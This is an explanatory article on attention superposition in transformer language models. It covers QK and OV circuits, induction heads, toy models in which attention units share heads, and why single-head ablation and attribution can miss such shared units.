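# Attention superposition: why features carried between token positions are hard to disentangle in transformer attention

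## How attention carries features between token positions

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that an attention layer in a transformer language model moves information in more distinct ways than it has attention heads, the components that move it. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps one vector for each token position, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. The stack alternates between multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately, and attention layers, which are the only part of the model that carries information from earlier positions to later ones. Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Early work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, often took the single head as its unit of study.

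At each position, the model starts from an embedding, a learned vector for the token there. Every layer then reads the current vector through a linear map and adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the logits at the last position determine the prediction.

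### One head, step by step

The text "Harry Potter smiled. Then Harry" has six tokens if each word and the full stop are one token each, and "Potter" is a good prediction for the seventh. We consider a single attention head at the sixth position. We write $i$ for the position that receives information, here the second "Harry", and $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$ when the head reads it.

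The head has four learned matrices. $W_Q$ turns the vector at the receiving position into a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. $W_K$ turns the vector at every position up to and including $i$ into a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$. The dot product of query and key gives a score for each pair of positions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who introduced the transformer, divide it by the square root of the query's length $d_k$, because they suspected that large products would leave the next step with extremely small gradients and so slow down training:

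$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

That next step is the softmax function, which converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

Positions after $i$ get no weight, since the model must not read the tokens it has to predict. For example, if "Potter" scores 5 and the other five positions score 0, softmax gives "Potter" a weight of about 0.97 and each of the others less than 0.01. The head's attention pattern is the full grid of these weights for a text.

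So far the head has only settled where to read. The third matrix, $W_V$, turns the vector at each position into a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The head adds up the values in proportion to the attention weights, and the fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the total back to the size of the residual stream. The head's output at position $i$ is therefore

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

With the invented weights above, nearly all the weight in this sum falls on the "Potter" term.

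Each attention head works with vectors that have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream it reads. The transformer of Vaswani and colleagues had 512-dimensional vectors and eight heads per layer, with queries, keys and values of 64 dimensions each. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads of 64 dimensions per layer, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 heads of 128. A value vector with 64 or 128 entries can hold only a small part of the information at a position.

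The weights must also sum to one, so a head always has to attend to something. Elhage and colleagues observed heads that attend to the first token of the text when no better match exists. The value vector there is small, so little information moves even though the attention weight is large. They therefore scale each weight by the length of the corresponding value vector before interpreting an attention pattern.

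### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

The four matrices act only in pairs. Leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

so only the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ matters for where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this half of the head the QK (query-key) circuit. The other product, $W_O W_V$, appears in the output formula and forms the OV (output-value) circuit, which fixes what the head reads at the attended position and what it writes at the attending one.

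An attention score is bilinear, meaning linear in either position's vector while the other stays fixed, and the softmax then makes each attention weight depend on the scores of all the other positions. The OV circuit, by contrast, is linear. Elhage and colleagues use this difference in a thought experiment where they run the model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed. On the second run each head is a linear map, and in a model without MLP layers, ignoring normalisation, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. This makes the OV circuit easy to trace but doesn't explain the attention patterns.

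Many models use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key maps according to token position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that attention scores in these models also depend on positional information that the residual stream does not contain.

Splitting a head this way also shows a limit on what one head can do. Elhage and colleagues studied one-layer models whose heads implement skip-trigrams, rules that predict token C when the current token is B and token A appeared somewhere earlier. Suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep ... in" and of "bay" after "keep ... at". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep". Its OV circuit receives only "keep", so it must promote both "mind" and "bay" whether the current token is "in" or "at". The head therefore also promotes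 "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their small models.

### Heads write into a shared sum

Vaswani and colleagues described an attention layer as one operation: place the results of all heads end to end in a long vector, then multiply by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and showed that the same calculation is a sum of independent outputs. With $h$ as an index over heads, the layer adds to the residual stream at position $i$

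$$\sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h x_j$$

The sum does not show which head wrote what. If one head writes 0.7 units along some direction and another writes 0.3, the stream receives one unit, just as if a single head had written all of it. A researcher with access to the model can compute each head's term separately, but later layers receive only the total, so they would work equally well however the heads divided it. Elhage and colleagues found a related difficulty when reading weights directly: a head may show no weight for some link because another head already attends to the same token and has the same effect.

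### Induction

Induction is the completion of a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If token B followed token A earlier, B becomes more likely as the next token when A appears again. For example, "Potter" becomes more likely after "Harry Potter ... Harry". He et al. use this example to illustrate an attention head with a recognisable function. Induction matters because it is simple and does not depend on what A and B are.

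In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define an induction head by two properties. The first is prefix matching, where the head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current one. The second is copying, where the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. They test both properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens so that ordinary word statistics cannot help.

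The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The residual stream at "Potter" then also contains the information that the preceding token was "Harry". In the later layer, the induction head computes its key at "Potter" from this added information and its query at the second "Harry" from the current token. The query and key match, so the attention score is high and the OV circuit copies "Potter" to the last position. Elhage and colleagues call this dependence of one head's keys on another head's output K-composition. The induction head's attention pattern clearly shows the link from "Harry" to "Potter", but explaining the link requires looking at the previous-token head in the earlier layer.

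Real models are more complicated than this account. After correcting a software error in one diagram, Elhage and colleagues reported that two of the induction heads in their two-layer model also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. In larger models, many heads take part. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) gives each head of Llama-3-8B a prefix-matching score, which is its average attention to tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current one. About 3% of the model's 1,024 heads, or roughly thirty, score 0.3 or more, and some reach 0.98. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found another group of heads that copies whole words or phrases, whereas ordinary induction heads copy single tokens. When they switched off the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages they would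 otherwise have copied word for word.

### Features and their superposition

Researchers usually assume that the information in the residual stream consists of features. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input, such as "the current token is a surname" or "this text is French". If the features present at a position have directions $d_f$ and strengths $a_f$, the vector there is approximately their weighted sum, $x = \sum_f a_f d_f$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) defend this view but concede that "feature" lacks a satisfactory definition. They consider defining a feature as any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They use the last definition, which they admit is slightly circular.

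A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, in which an active feature makes every feature whose direction overlaps with its own appear slightly active too. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

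The toy model in the 2022 paper compresses a list of feature values $f$ into a shorter vector $Wf$ and estimates the originals as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the model represents depends on sparsity. When features are active most of the time, it represents the two most important at right angles and drops the rest. At 80% sparsity it represents four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, a fully active feature produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias $b$ can remove the positive ones. The paper cautions that it remains "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

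Superposition bears directly on attention. Substituting the sum of features into the output formula gives

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \sum_f a_{f,j}\, W_O W_V d_f$$

where $a_{f,j}$ is the strength of feature $f$ at position $j$. A single attention weight multiplies every feature that the OV circuit reads at that position, so a head cannot attend strongly for one of them and weakly for another. If the directions also overlap, the head picks up traces of features that were never present. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of research on attention, draws the same consequence: overlapping features make it hard to isolate what passes between positions.

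### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the procedure. Researchers collect a large sample of activations from one place in a language model, train the autoencoder on them, treat its weights as a dictionary of features, and interpret each entry. In a common form, an encoder computes feature strengths $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, x + b)$ for a dictionary much larger than the number of dimensions, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f$. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They found more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons, according to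 Anthropic's short summary of the paper.

Training balances two quantities. Reconstruction error, usually the mean squared error (MSE) between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, measures how much the dictionary loses. L0 is the average number of features active at once, and a lower L0 means a sparser description. Because a count is awkward to optimise, many training recipes penalise the sum of the feature strengths:

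$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_f |f|$$

Raising $\lambda$ lowers L0 and increases the error. A TopK SAE instead keeps only the $K$ strongest features on each token, which sets L0 in advance. Either L0 or the error is easy to improve by worsening the other, so a fair way to compare two dictionaries is to see which has the lower L0 at equal error.

Even features that score well on both may not be the ones the model computes with. Anthropic's interpretability team worried in a collection of informal research notes, *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), that such decompositions might be "a convenient lens which might reveal some features while obscuring others". Interpreting the features adds further uncertainty. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) says that researchers usually infer a feature's meaning from the texts that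 activate it most, and calls this practice subjective and often incomplete or inaccurate.

A transcoder is built much like an SAE, with a large dictionary and few active features, but instead of reconstructing its input, it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input. It can therefore stand in for the layer. Researchers have used transcoders mainly to replace MLP layers and then graph which features influenced which on a given prompt. As Kamath and colleagues note, these transcoders read and write at only one position. Features at different positions can influence each other only through attention, and researchers took the attention patterns as given when they drew the graphs.

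### What are the parts of attention?

Activations can be broken down into features, but attention may not break down as neatly into heads, even though each head has its own QK and OV circuits. A model's architect chooses the number of heads and has no reason to know how many separate jobs the layer will learn. He et al. observe that most heads spread their attention over diverse contexts and lack a clear function.

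They call the elementary piece of the computation an attention unit. A unit consists of a rule for which positions it links and a specification of what it carries between them. In the induction example, one unit links a repeated "Harry" to the token after the earlier "Harry" and carries that token's identity. A unit need not coincide with a head. The definition does assume that the rule and the carried information belong together. In *Progress on Attention*, another informal note from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues treat that assumption as a question to test.

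Older work uses other names for an attention unit. Anthropic's May 2023 notes use "attentional feature" for a relationship between a pair of tokens that a linear combination of heads implements, and Jermyn et al. use "attention feature". He et al. dropped the word "feature" because it already denotes a direction in activation space. Such a direction exists at a single position, whereas an attention unit relates two positions and may carry a feature from one to the other.

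## What attention superposition is, and the toy models behind it

An attention layer is in superposition when it has more attention units than heads, so the units share heads. He and colleagues hypothesise that language models contain such layers, and they expect to find units spread over several heads and heads that take part in several units. In the "Harry Potter" example, one head might carry two thirds of the information about "Potter" to the second "Harry" and another head the remaining third. Either head might also link closing brackets to opening ones.

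Each of these signs can appear without the other, and neither requires more units than heads. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes small transformers with two, three or four heads that all learn to add five-digit numbers. With three heads, the attention patterns do not overlap, and switching off any head raises the loss, the error that training minimises. With two heads, one head attends to several pairs of tokens, which suggests that it does several jobs. With four, two heads share the same attention pattern and switching off one of them still raises the loss, so they seem to split one unit between them, even though the model had more heads than it needed. Because head outputs add up, the model can split a unit this way without performing worse.

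Finding a unit in two heads therefore doesn't prove that heads are scarce. To show scarcity, researchers needed a case with a known number of units, larger than the number of heads. They looked for one in toy models, which are very small networks trained on artificial data.

### Skip-trigrams that share an earlier token

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan set out the idea of attention superposition in Anthropic's May 2023 notes, which are meant to be read like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. They argued by analogy that because simple networks can represent more sparse features than they have neurons, attention layers may hold more units than they have heads. They used skip-trigrams as their units, but called this a restricted definition and expected more general kinds of unit to exist.

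They trained small one-layer transformers with trivial embeddings and unembeddings on sequences of random tokens. Certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance, and these were the only pattern to learn. Several of them shared an earlier token but needed different predictions depending on the current one. Two such rules, with numbers as the names of tokens, are

- 0 … 1 → 4
- 0 … 2 → 5

The notes call these rules OV-incoherent. If a single head implements both by attending to token 0, it makes the same kind of error as "keep ... at mind", because its OV circuit receives only token 0 and cannot adapt its output to the current token.

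A model with enough heads could avoid the problem by giving each incompatible trigram its own head, which attends to token 0 only when the right current token is present. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan instead gave their models more incompatible trigrams than heads. In the model they diagrammed, every trigram was spread over at least two heads. They concluded that researchers should be cautious when studying a head in isolation, because interpreting only part of a circuit in superposition can be misleading. They also saw hints of geometric structure in models with many trigrams, but the diagrams of those models were too complex to read. They had not yet worked out what algorithm the heads were running.

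### Two heads turn out to be enough

Two months later, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* that they now understood a simpler model with two heads. Two heads can handle a large number of these trigrams with zero loss.

Head 0 always attends from the current token to itself. Its OV circuit therefore receives the current token, which the single head above never saw, and acts as a lookup table: token 1 raises the logit of 4, and token 2 raises the logit of 5. It does this whether or not token 0 occurred earlier. Head 1 supplies the missing condition. If token 0 is in the text, head 1 attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of head 0's output. With $c$ for the size of the change in the logit, the four cases are:

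| Text | Head 0 writes | Head 1 attends to | Head 1 writes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | $+c$ on 4 | 0 | nothing | $+c$ on 4 |
| 0 … 2 | $+c$ on 5 | 0 | nothing | $+c$ on 5 |
| … 1, without 0 | $+c$ on 4 | 1 | $-c$ on 4 | zero |
| … 2, without 0 | $+c$ on 5 | 2 | $-c$ on 5 | zero |

Where the sum is zero, the model assigns every next token equal probability, which is correct for random text. Another rule, such as 0 … 3 → 6, adds an entry to each head's lookup table but does not require another head. The May experiment had wrongly counted each trigram as something the heads had to represent separately.

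Trained models do not divide the work this neatly. Conerly, Jermyn and Olah found that the two heads split the trigrams between them. Even so, they wrote that they "no longer feel certain" that attention head superposition was the best description, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space.

The May warning about single heads still holds after the July result. Someone who examined only head 1 would conclude that its function is to suppress token 4 after token 1, and would miss that the suppression cancels another head's output. But two heads can run the algorithm without error, so scarcity no longer explains why the heads depend on each other.

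### A task with a fixed current token

Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe looked for a different reason for attention heads to share work. In an informal post, *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* (2023), they keep the current token fixed and make the correct output depend on two earlier tokens together. A head that attends to one of these tokens would need to copy different information depending on the other, which it is not attending to.

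The inputs use the tokens 0 to 11. In a signal sequence, the last token is 0 and exactly two earlier tokens come from the range 1 to 4. Each unordered pair, including pairs of the same token, has its own completion, so the model has ten completions to learn. For example, "1 … 4 0" continues with 3 and "3 … 3 0" with 7. The remaining sequences are noise, with context and completion drawn at random from 5 to 11. A one-layer model with two heads of five dimensions each and no MLP solves the task with perfect accuracy.

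In the example that Greenspan and Wynroe describe, each head attends almost entirely to a single signal token, chosen by a fixed order of preference. Head 0 prefers 2, then 3, then 4, then 1, and head 1 has the reverse order. So if the text contains two different signal tokens, each head attends to a different one.

The order also carries information. When head 0 attends to 3, there can be no 2 in the text, since head 0 would have attended to that instead. Its OV circuit can therefore leave out the completion for the pair (2, 3). On "3 … 4 0" the calculation runs as follows:

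1. Head 0 attends to 3 and raises the completions for (3, 3), (3, 4) and (1, 3).
2. Head 1 attends to 4 and raises the completions for (4, 4), (3, 4) and (2, 4). It leaves out (1, 4), because it would have attended to a 1 had there been one.
3. Only (3, 4) receives support from both heads, and it wins.

Repeated tokens work too. On "2 … 2 0", head 0 attends to 2, its highest-priority token. This rules out no other token, so head 0 supports all four pairs that contain a 2. Head 1 also attends to 2, but 2 is its lowest-priority token, so this rules out every other signal token and leaves only (2, 2).

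Greenspan and Wynroe saw this as heads computing in superposition. They also reported that one head can solve the task if it has at least four dimensions, and their example heads had five. A reader described such a solution in the comments. The head attends equally to both signal tokens. For each token $t$ it reads, the OV circuit adds 3 to the completion for $(t, t)$ and 2 to the completion for every pair that combines $t$ with a different token. On "1 … 4 0", where each token gets an attention weight of one half, (1, 4) scores 2, (1, 1) and (4, 4) score 1.5, and no other pair scores more than 1. On "3 … 3 0", (3, 3) scores 3 and the other pairs with a 3 score 2. The right completion always scores highest, and larger weights increase the margin. This solution needs four dimensions because the OV circuit must write four independent vectors, one for each signal token.

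The reader objected more broadly that ten trigrams in two heads are not superposition, because one-layer transformers were never limited to one trigram per head. If trigrams count as units anyway, almost any task would count as superposition. On this view, the interesting case is a model with more sparse things to represent than components, so that no linear transformation can recover them all. A model that spreads one thing over several components, perhaps because this makes errors less damaging, is a different and easier case.

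One of the post's authors largely agreed, and accepted that interference between heads was not enough for "true" superposition, but defended two observations. Two heads with one dimension each can still solve the task, even though the simple solution is not available to them. When the heads have four or more dimensions, the simple solution is available, but two-head models still learn the reversed orders of preference. Greenspan and Wynroe did not vary how often signal tokens appear, so their experiment cannot show whether sparsity encourages this arrangement the way it encourages superposition of features.

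### Five units in two heads

Both disputes depended on how many units a task really contains. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly avoided the question in their next model, described briefly in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), by building the units into the data. They generated random, highly sparse OV weights for five attention heads and kept them fixed. For each training example, they then drew a residual stream of random numbers over several tokens and a random, highly sparse attention pattern for each head. The target was the ReLU of the sum of the heads' outputs.

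The model has to reproduce this target with two heads. It receives the five true attention patterns rather than computing its own, and learns a matrix $M$ that mixes them into two. The same matrix mixes the five sets of OV weights into two. A ReLU follows, and training minimises the mean squared error against the target.

To see what this does, let $i$ and $j$ now number the units rather than token positions. Let $X$ be the residual stream with one row per position, $A_i$ the attention pattern of unit $i$ and $W_i$ its OV weights, arranged to act on rows. Unit $i$ alone would produce $A_i X W_i$, so the target is

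$$Y = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i A_i X W_i\Big)$$

Head $h$ of the small model has the pattern $\sum_i M_{hi} A_i$ and the OV weights $\sum_j M_{hj} W_j$. Before the ReLU, the two heads together produce

$$\sum_h \Big(\sum_i M_{hi} A_i\Big) X \Big(\sum_j M_{hj} W_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} \Big(\sum_h M_{hi} M_{hj}\Big) A_i X W_j = \sum_{i,j} (M^\top M)_{ij}\, A_i X W_j$$

The terms with $i = j$ are the outputs the model should produce. In every other term, the layer attends with the pattern of unit $i$ but copies the content of unit $j$. The size of each term depends on $(M^\top M)_{ij}$, which is the dot product $m_i \cdot m_j$ of columns $i$ and $j$ of $M$. The two entries of $m_i$ give unit $i$'s share in each head. The output would be exact before the ReLU if every column had length one and were at right angles to all the others. Only two such columns fit in two dimensions, so the model must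 either let the five units interfere or leave some of them out.

Jermyn, Olah and Conerly plotted the five columns and found a geometry that strongly reminded them of the toy models of 2022, where five features in two dimensions formed a pentagon. As an illustration, suppose the columns are unit vectors 72° apart. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 \\ 0 & 0.95 & 0.59 & -0.59 & -0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

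Each row is a head and each column is a unit. The first head takes part in all five units, and units 2 to 5 are each spread across both heads.

Now let only unit 1 be active, linking the current position to an earlier one. Suppose each unit's OV circuit would read the value 1 there and write it to an output entry of its own. The target is $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, but the two heads add the same false readings as in the pentagon of features:

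$$(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31)$$

By removing the two negative entries, the ReLU lowers the squared error from 1.5 to 0.19.

Without the ReLU, sharing heads would have no benefit. Giving two units a head each and dropping the other three gives an average squared error of 0.6 if the five units are equally likely to be the active one. A pentagon without a ReLU can at best match that error, and only with shorter columns, which shrink the correct output along with the interference. With the ReLU, the best pentagon has an error of about 0.16. Elhage and colleagues likewise found that superposition compresses features more than a linear model could, but the interference has to pass through a nonlinear filter.

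Sparse OV circuits also make it easier for the ReLU to remove interference. In the example, each unit wrote to a different entry, so interference appeared where the target was zero and the ReLU could remove the negative part. Suppose instead that all five units write to the same entry. Unit 1 contributes 1, its two neighbours together add 0.62, and the other two together subtract 1.62. The total is zero, and the ReLU cannot recover the lost output. Dense OV circuits are less extreme than this, but their outputs overlap in the same way. This may be why Anthropic tended to see no signs of superposition when the OV circuits were dense, although the notes give no explanation.

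Attention patterns need to be sparse for a similar reason. If units 1 and 3 both link the same two positions, the two heads produce 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for unit 2, which is inactive but lies between them in the pentagon. The layer would mostly copy the wrong information. Superposition therefore works only if units that interfere rarely act on the same pair of positions.

He and colleagues cite the five-unit model as a direct demonstration of attention superposition, and Jermyn and colleagues later wrote that a toy model of this kind was part of why they prioritized the subject. The model shows that sharing heads can reduce error when units outnumber heads, but it leaves out much of what a real head does. The five patterns are given in advance, so the model does not show whether one QK circuit could produce a mixture of them. The mixing matrix can also give a pattern a negative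 weight, while softmax produces only positive ones. And the researchers chose to use the same matrix for the patterns and the OV weights, whereas a transformer learns its QK and OV circuits separately.

### Exact composition and shared capacity

The mixing formula also helps to settle what the earlier disagreement was about. Suppose there are only two units, and let

$$M = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

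Each unit now spreads evenly over both heads and each head serves both units, so the model shows both of the signs that He and colleagues expect. But $M^\top M$ is the identity matrix, so all cross terms cancel and the output is exact on every input, even when both units are active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) treats superposition as a special kind of distributed representation in which a layer of $n$ dimensions represents many more than $n$ features. By that standard, the two-unit model has a distributed representation but no superposition.

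The two-head algorithm of July 2023 is similar, because its heads depend on each other completely but their sum is still exact. Greenspan and Wynroe's task has a single-head solution, so the two five-dimensional heads there were not short of capacity either. The pentagon's errors, by contrast, come from having too few heads, and five heads would remove them. *Gated Attention Blocks*, another informal post, studies a kind of head superposition with constructive and destructive interference between head outputs, a description that fits both kinds of case.

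A small example in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) combines the two. Two heads have to produce one of three answers, A, B or C, depending on the context. Head X is active in contexts A and B and writes $A + 2B - 2C$, while head Y is active in contexts A and C and writes $A - 2B + 2C$. In context A both heads are active, the B and C terms cancel, and the sum is $2A$. In context B only X is active, so the correct answer, B, scores 2, but A also scores 1. In context C only Y is active, and A again scores 1 when it shouldn't. The correct answer always scores highest, so a final step that picks the largest score still gives the correct answer, but the error remains in the residual stream. The researchers originally looked for a real case of this in how language models recall facts, but did not find one.

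It can be hard to tell from a trained model which case applies. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trains one attention layer to solve two regression problems from examples in its input. With four heads, each problem gets one head with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. In an experiment with three heads, one head acted as the positive head for one problem and the negative head for the other. The paper calls this superposition but reports that the model still effectively implements two independent predictors. A model can have fewer heads than the usual solution and still have enough to be accurate, as the two-head algorithm had already shown.

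*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) tests for superposition by altering individual attention heads in a small transformer. In the second layer, the heads' average attention to the correct token levels off at about 0.8. When the researchers sharpened one head's attention without changing the others, the model's performance often got worse. They present this as preliminary evidence that the heads are in superposition. The result suggests that the heads depend on one another's imperfections, but exact composition could produce the same effect, since changing one of two heads that cancel each other would also disrupt the output.

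In the two-unit model, adding the two heads' patterns and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ exactly recovers the first unit's pattern, and subtracting them instead recovers the second's. But no linear combination of two heads' patterns can recover five independent patterns, so a method that separates units in true superposition has to use something else about them, such as the fact that few are active at once.

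## Why studying one head or one layer at a time misses it

Suppose an attention layer has two heads, A and B, and three units that share them as follows:

| Unit | Links | Carries | Share in head A | Share in head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a closing bracket to its opening bracket | the kind of bracket | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | a currency to the amount before it | the amount | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | the second "Harry" to the earlier "Potter" | the name "Potter" | 0.7 | 0.7 |

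The mixing formula from the five-unit model also applies here. Head A's pattern is the pattern of unit 1 plus 0.7 times the pattern of unit 3, and its OV weights blend the two units in the same proportions. The example avoids interference by assuming that each unit reads a kind of information that is missing at the positions the other two link. When only unit 3 is active, each head delivers 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of unit 3's output, and the whole layer delivers 0.98.

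### Reading a head's attention pattern

People often label a head by looking at the texts where it attends most strongly. Head A's strongest links run between brackets, and head B's run from currencies to amounts. Unit 3 only reaches 0.7 in either head, so someone who looks only at the strongest links will report a bracket head and a currency head, but no head for repeated names. Head A's weaker links reveal a second behaviour, but not that head B produces half of it.

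Real heads do have several behaviours. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an interactive tool for inspecting heads and use it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. One head they examined was known from earlier work on how the model tracks line width. It attends from a newline to the previous newline and computes the line's width with help from character-counting heads in the layer before. On ordinary text, the same head does two unrelated things. The model's tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, and the head attends from "776" back to "1" in 1776. The tokenizer also splits long words, and the head attends from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability".

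Three kinds of token pair may not correspond to three behaviours, because different tokens can produce similar queries and keys. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs where its output was largest. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters that matched the three behaviours, which the researchers had defined beforehand with fixed rules about tokens. They treat this as a source of hypotheses rather than a test, since the directions with the most variation may have no effect on the attention score. A more direct test would split the head into three heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original. Nobody has yet done this for the line-width head.

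A head's attention pattern can show a behaviour clearly without showing its limits. When Luger and colleagues tried successive years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor a breakdown of individual attention scores into features had suggested a cut-off, and the study does not explain it. Another head might handle the remaining thirteen years, which would make this a unit shared between heads, but the study does not report one.

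The line-width head is polysemantic, but that does not establish superposition. An MLP neuron writes along a single direction, so if it has several meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head's output has many dimensions, so the head can write each behaviour along its own direction. In the constructed example, head A would still have two behaviours even if unit 3 sat entirely in head A. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head is a case of superposition. They suspect that some units spread over several heads, but say they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM".

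They would be interested in a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. They would also be interested in a behaviour hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to have a clear function when it is strongly active. Unit 3 is a small version of this second case. Other methods already find pieces of attention that span several heads. He and colleagues report this for about 25% of the units their method learned, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, report it for most of the weight components they found in the attention layers of a small model. As in the toy models, such sharing does not by itself show that heads are scarce.

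### Removing a head

Researchers often test a head by removing it, which means setting its output to zero or replacing it with the head's output on an unrelated text. In the example, with each unit active on its own and head outputs set to zero, this leaves the following strengths:

| | Nothing removed | Head A removed | Head B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
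| Unit 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |

Removing head A deletes unit 1 and halves unit 3, but the average loss over ordinary text combines both effects in one number. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removal then shows that a head is important but not what it does.

Removing one head at a time can miss unit 3 even when the test uses only repeated names. With one head gone, the unit is at half strength, which may still be enough to keep "Potter" as the most likely next token. A researcher who checks only the top prediction would then conclude that neither head matters for names, although removing both eliminates the unit completely.

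Studying one head at a time may miss more in larger models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studies heads that help distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. Removing heads reduced the study's measure of this ability about 30 times more in a model with 14 million parameters than in one with 410 million. The larger model has 384 heads, 16 times as many as the smaller one, and the study suggests that their functions may overlap. But this comparison can't show whether any overlap is superposition or just redundancy, with several heads doing the same job.

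### Crediting heads with their direct effect

A researcher can also measure a head's effect without altering the model. The final residual stream is a sum that includes each head's output, and the logits are a linear function of that sum if the last normalisation step is held fixed. The researcher can therefore calculate how much each head's output raises the logit of the correct next token. Rushing and Nanda (2024) call this the head's direct effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

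Suppose unit 3 at full strength raises the logit of "Potter" by 1. Heads A and B are then each credited with 0.49. The total is right, but a list of heads with a direct effect above 0.5 would leave out both heads and therefore miss the whole unit.

The credit also combines everything a head does for the same token. A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so one remedy is to calculate the credit for each position separately. *Summing Up the Facts* applies this to prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" in the language model Pythia-2.8B. Some heads get nearly all their credit from the subject ("The Colosseum") and others from the relation ("is in the country of"). In the paper, a head counts as a subject head or a relation head if, on average, one source contributes more than ten times as much as the other, and as a mixed head otherwise.

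For example, one mixed head in layer 23 raises the logit of "Italy" by 0.96 through its attention to the subject and by 0.30 through attention to the relation. It mostly extracts facts about the Colosseum from the subject, such as "Italy" and "Rome", and countries in general from the relation, though it often favours the correct country. The head's total contribution to the "Italy" logit would not show this difference.

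It is less clear whether a mixed head combines two separate units, because earlier heads may already have copied information about the subject to the relation's tokens. To test this, the researchers blocked attention to the subject from all relation tokens except the last. For the Colosseum, "Italy" fell from first to sixteenth among the tokens that the layer-23 head promoted from the relation. For the Eiffel Tower and the Taj Mahal, the correct country stayed first. So at least for the Colosseum, some of what the head seemed to get from the relation had come from the subject.

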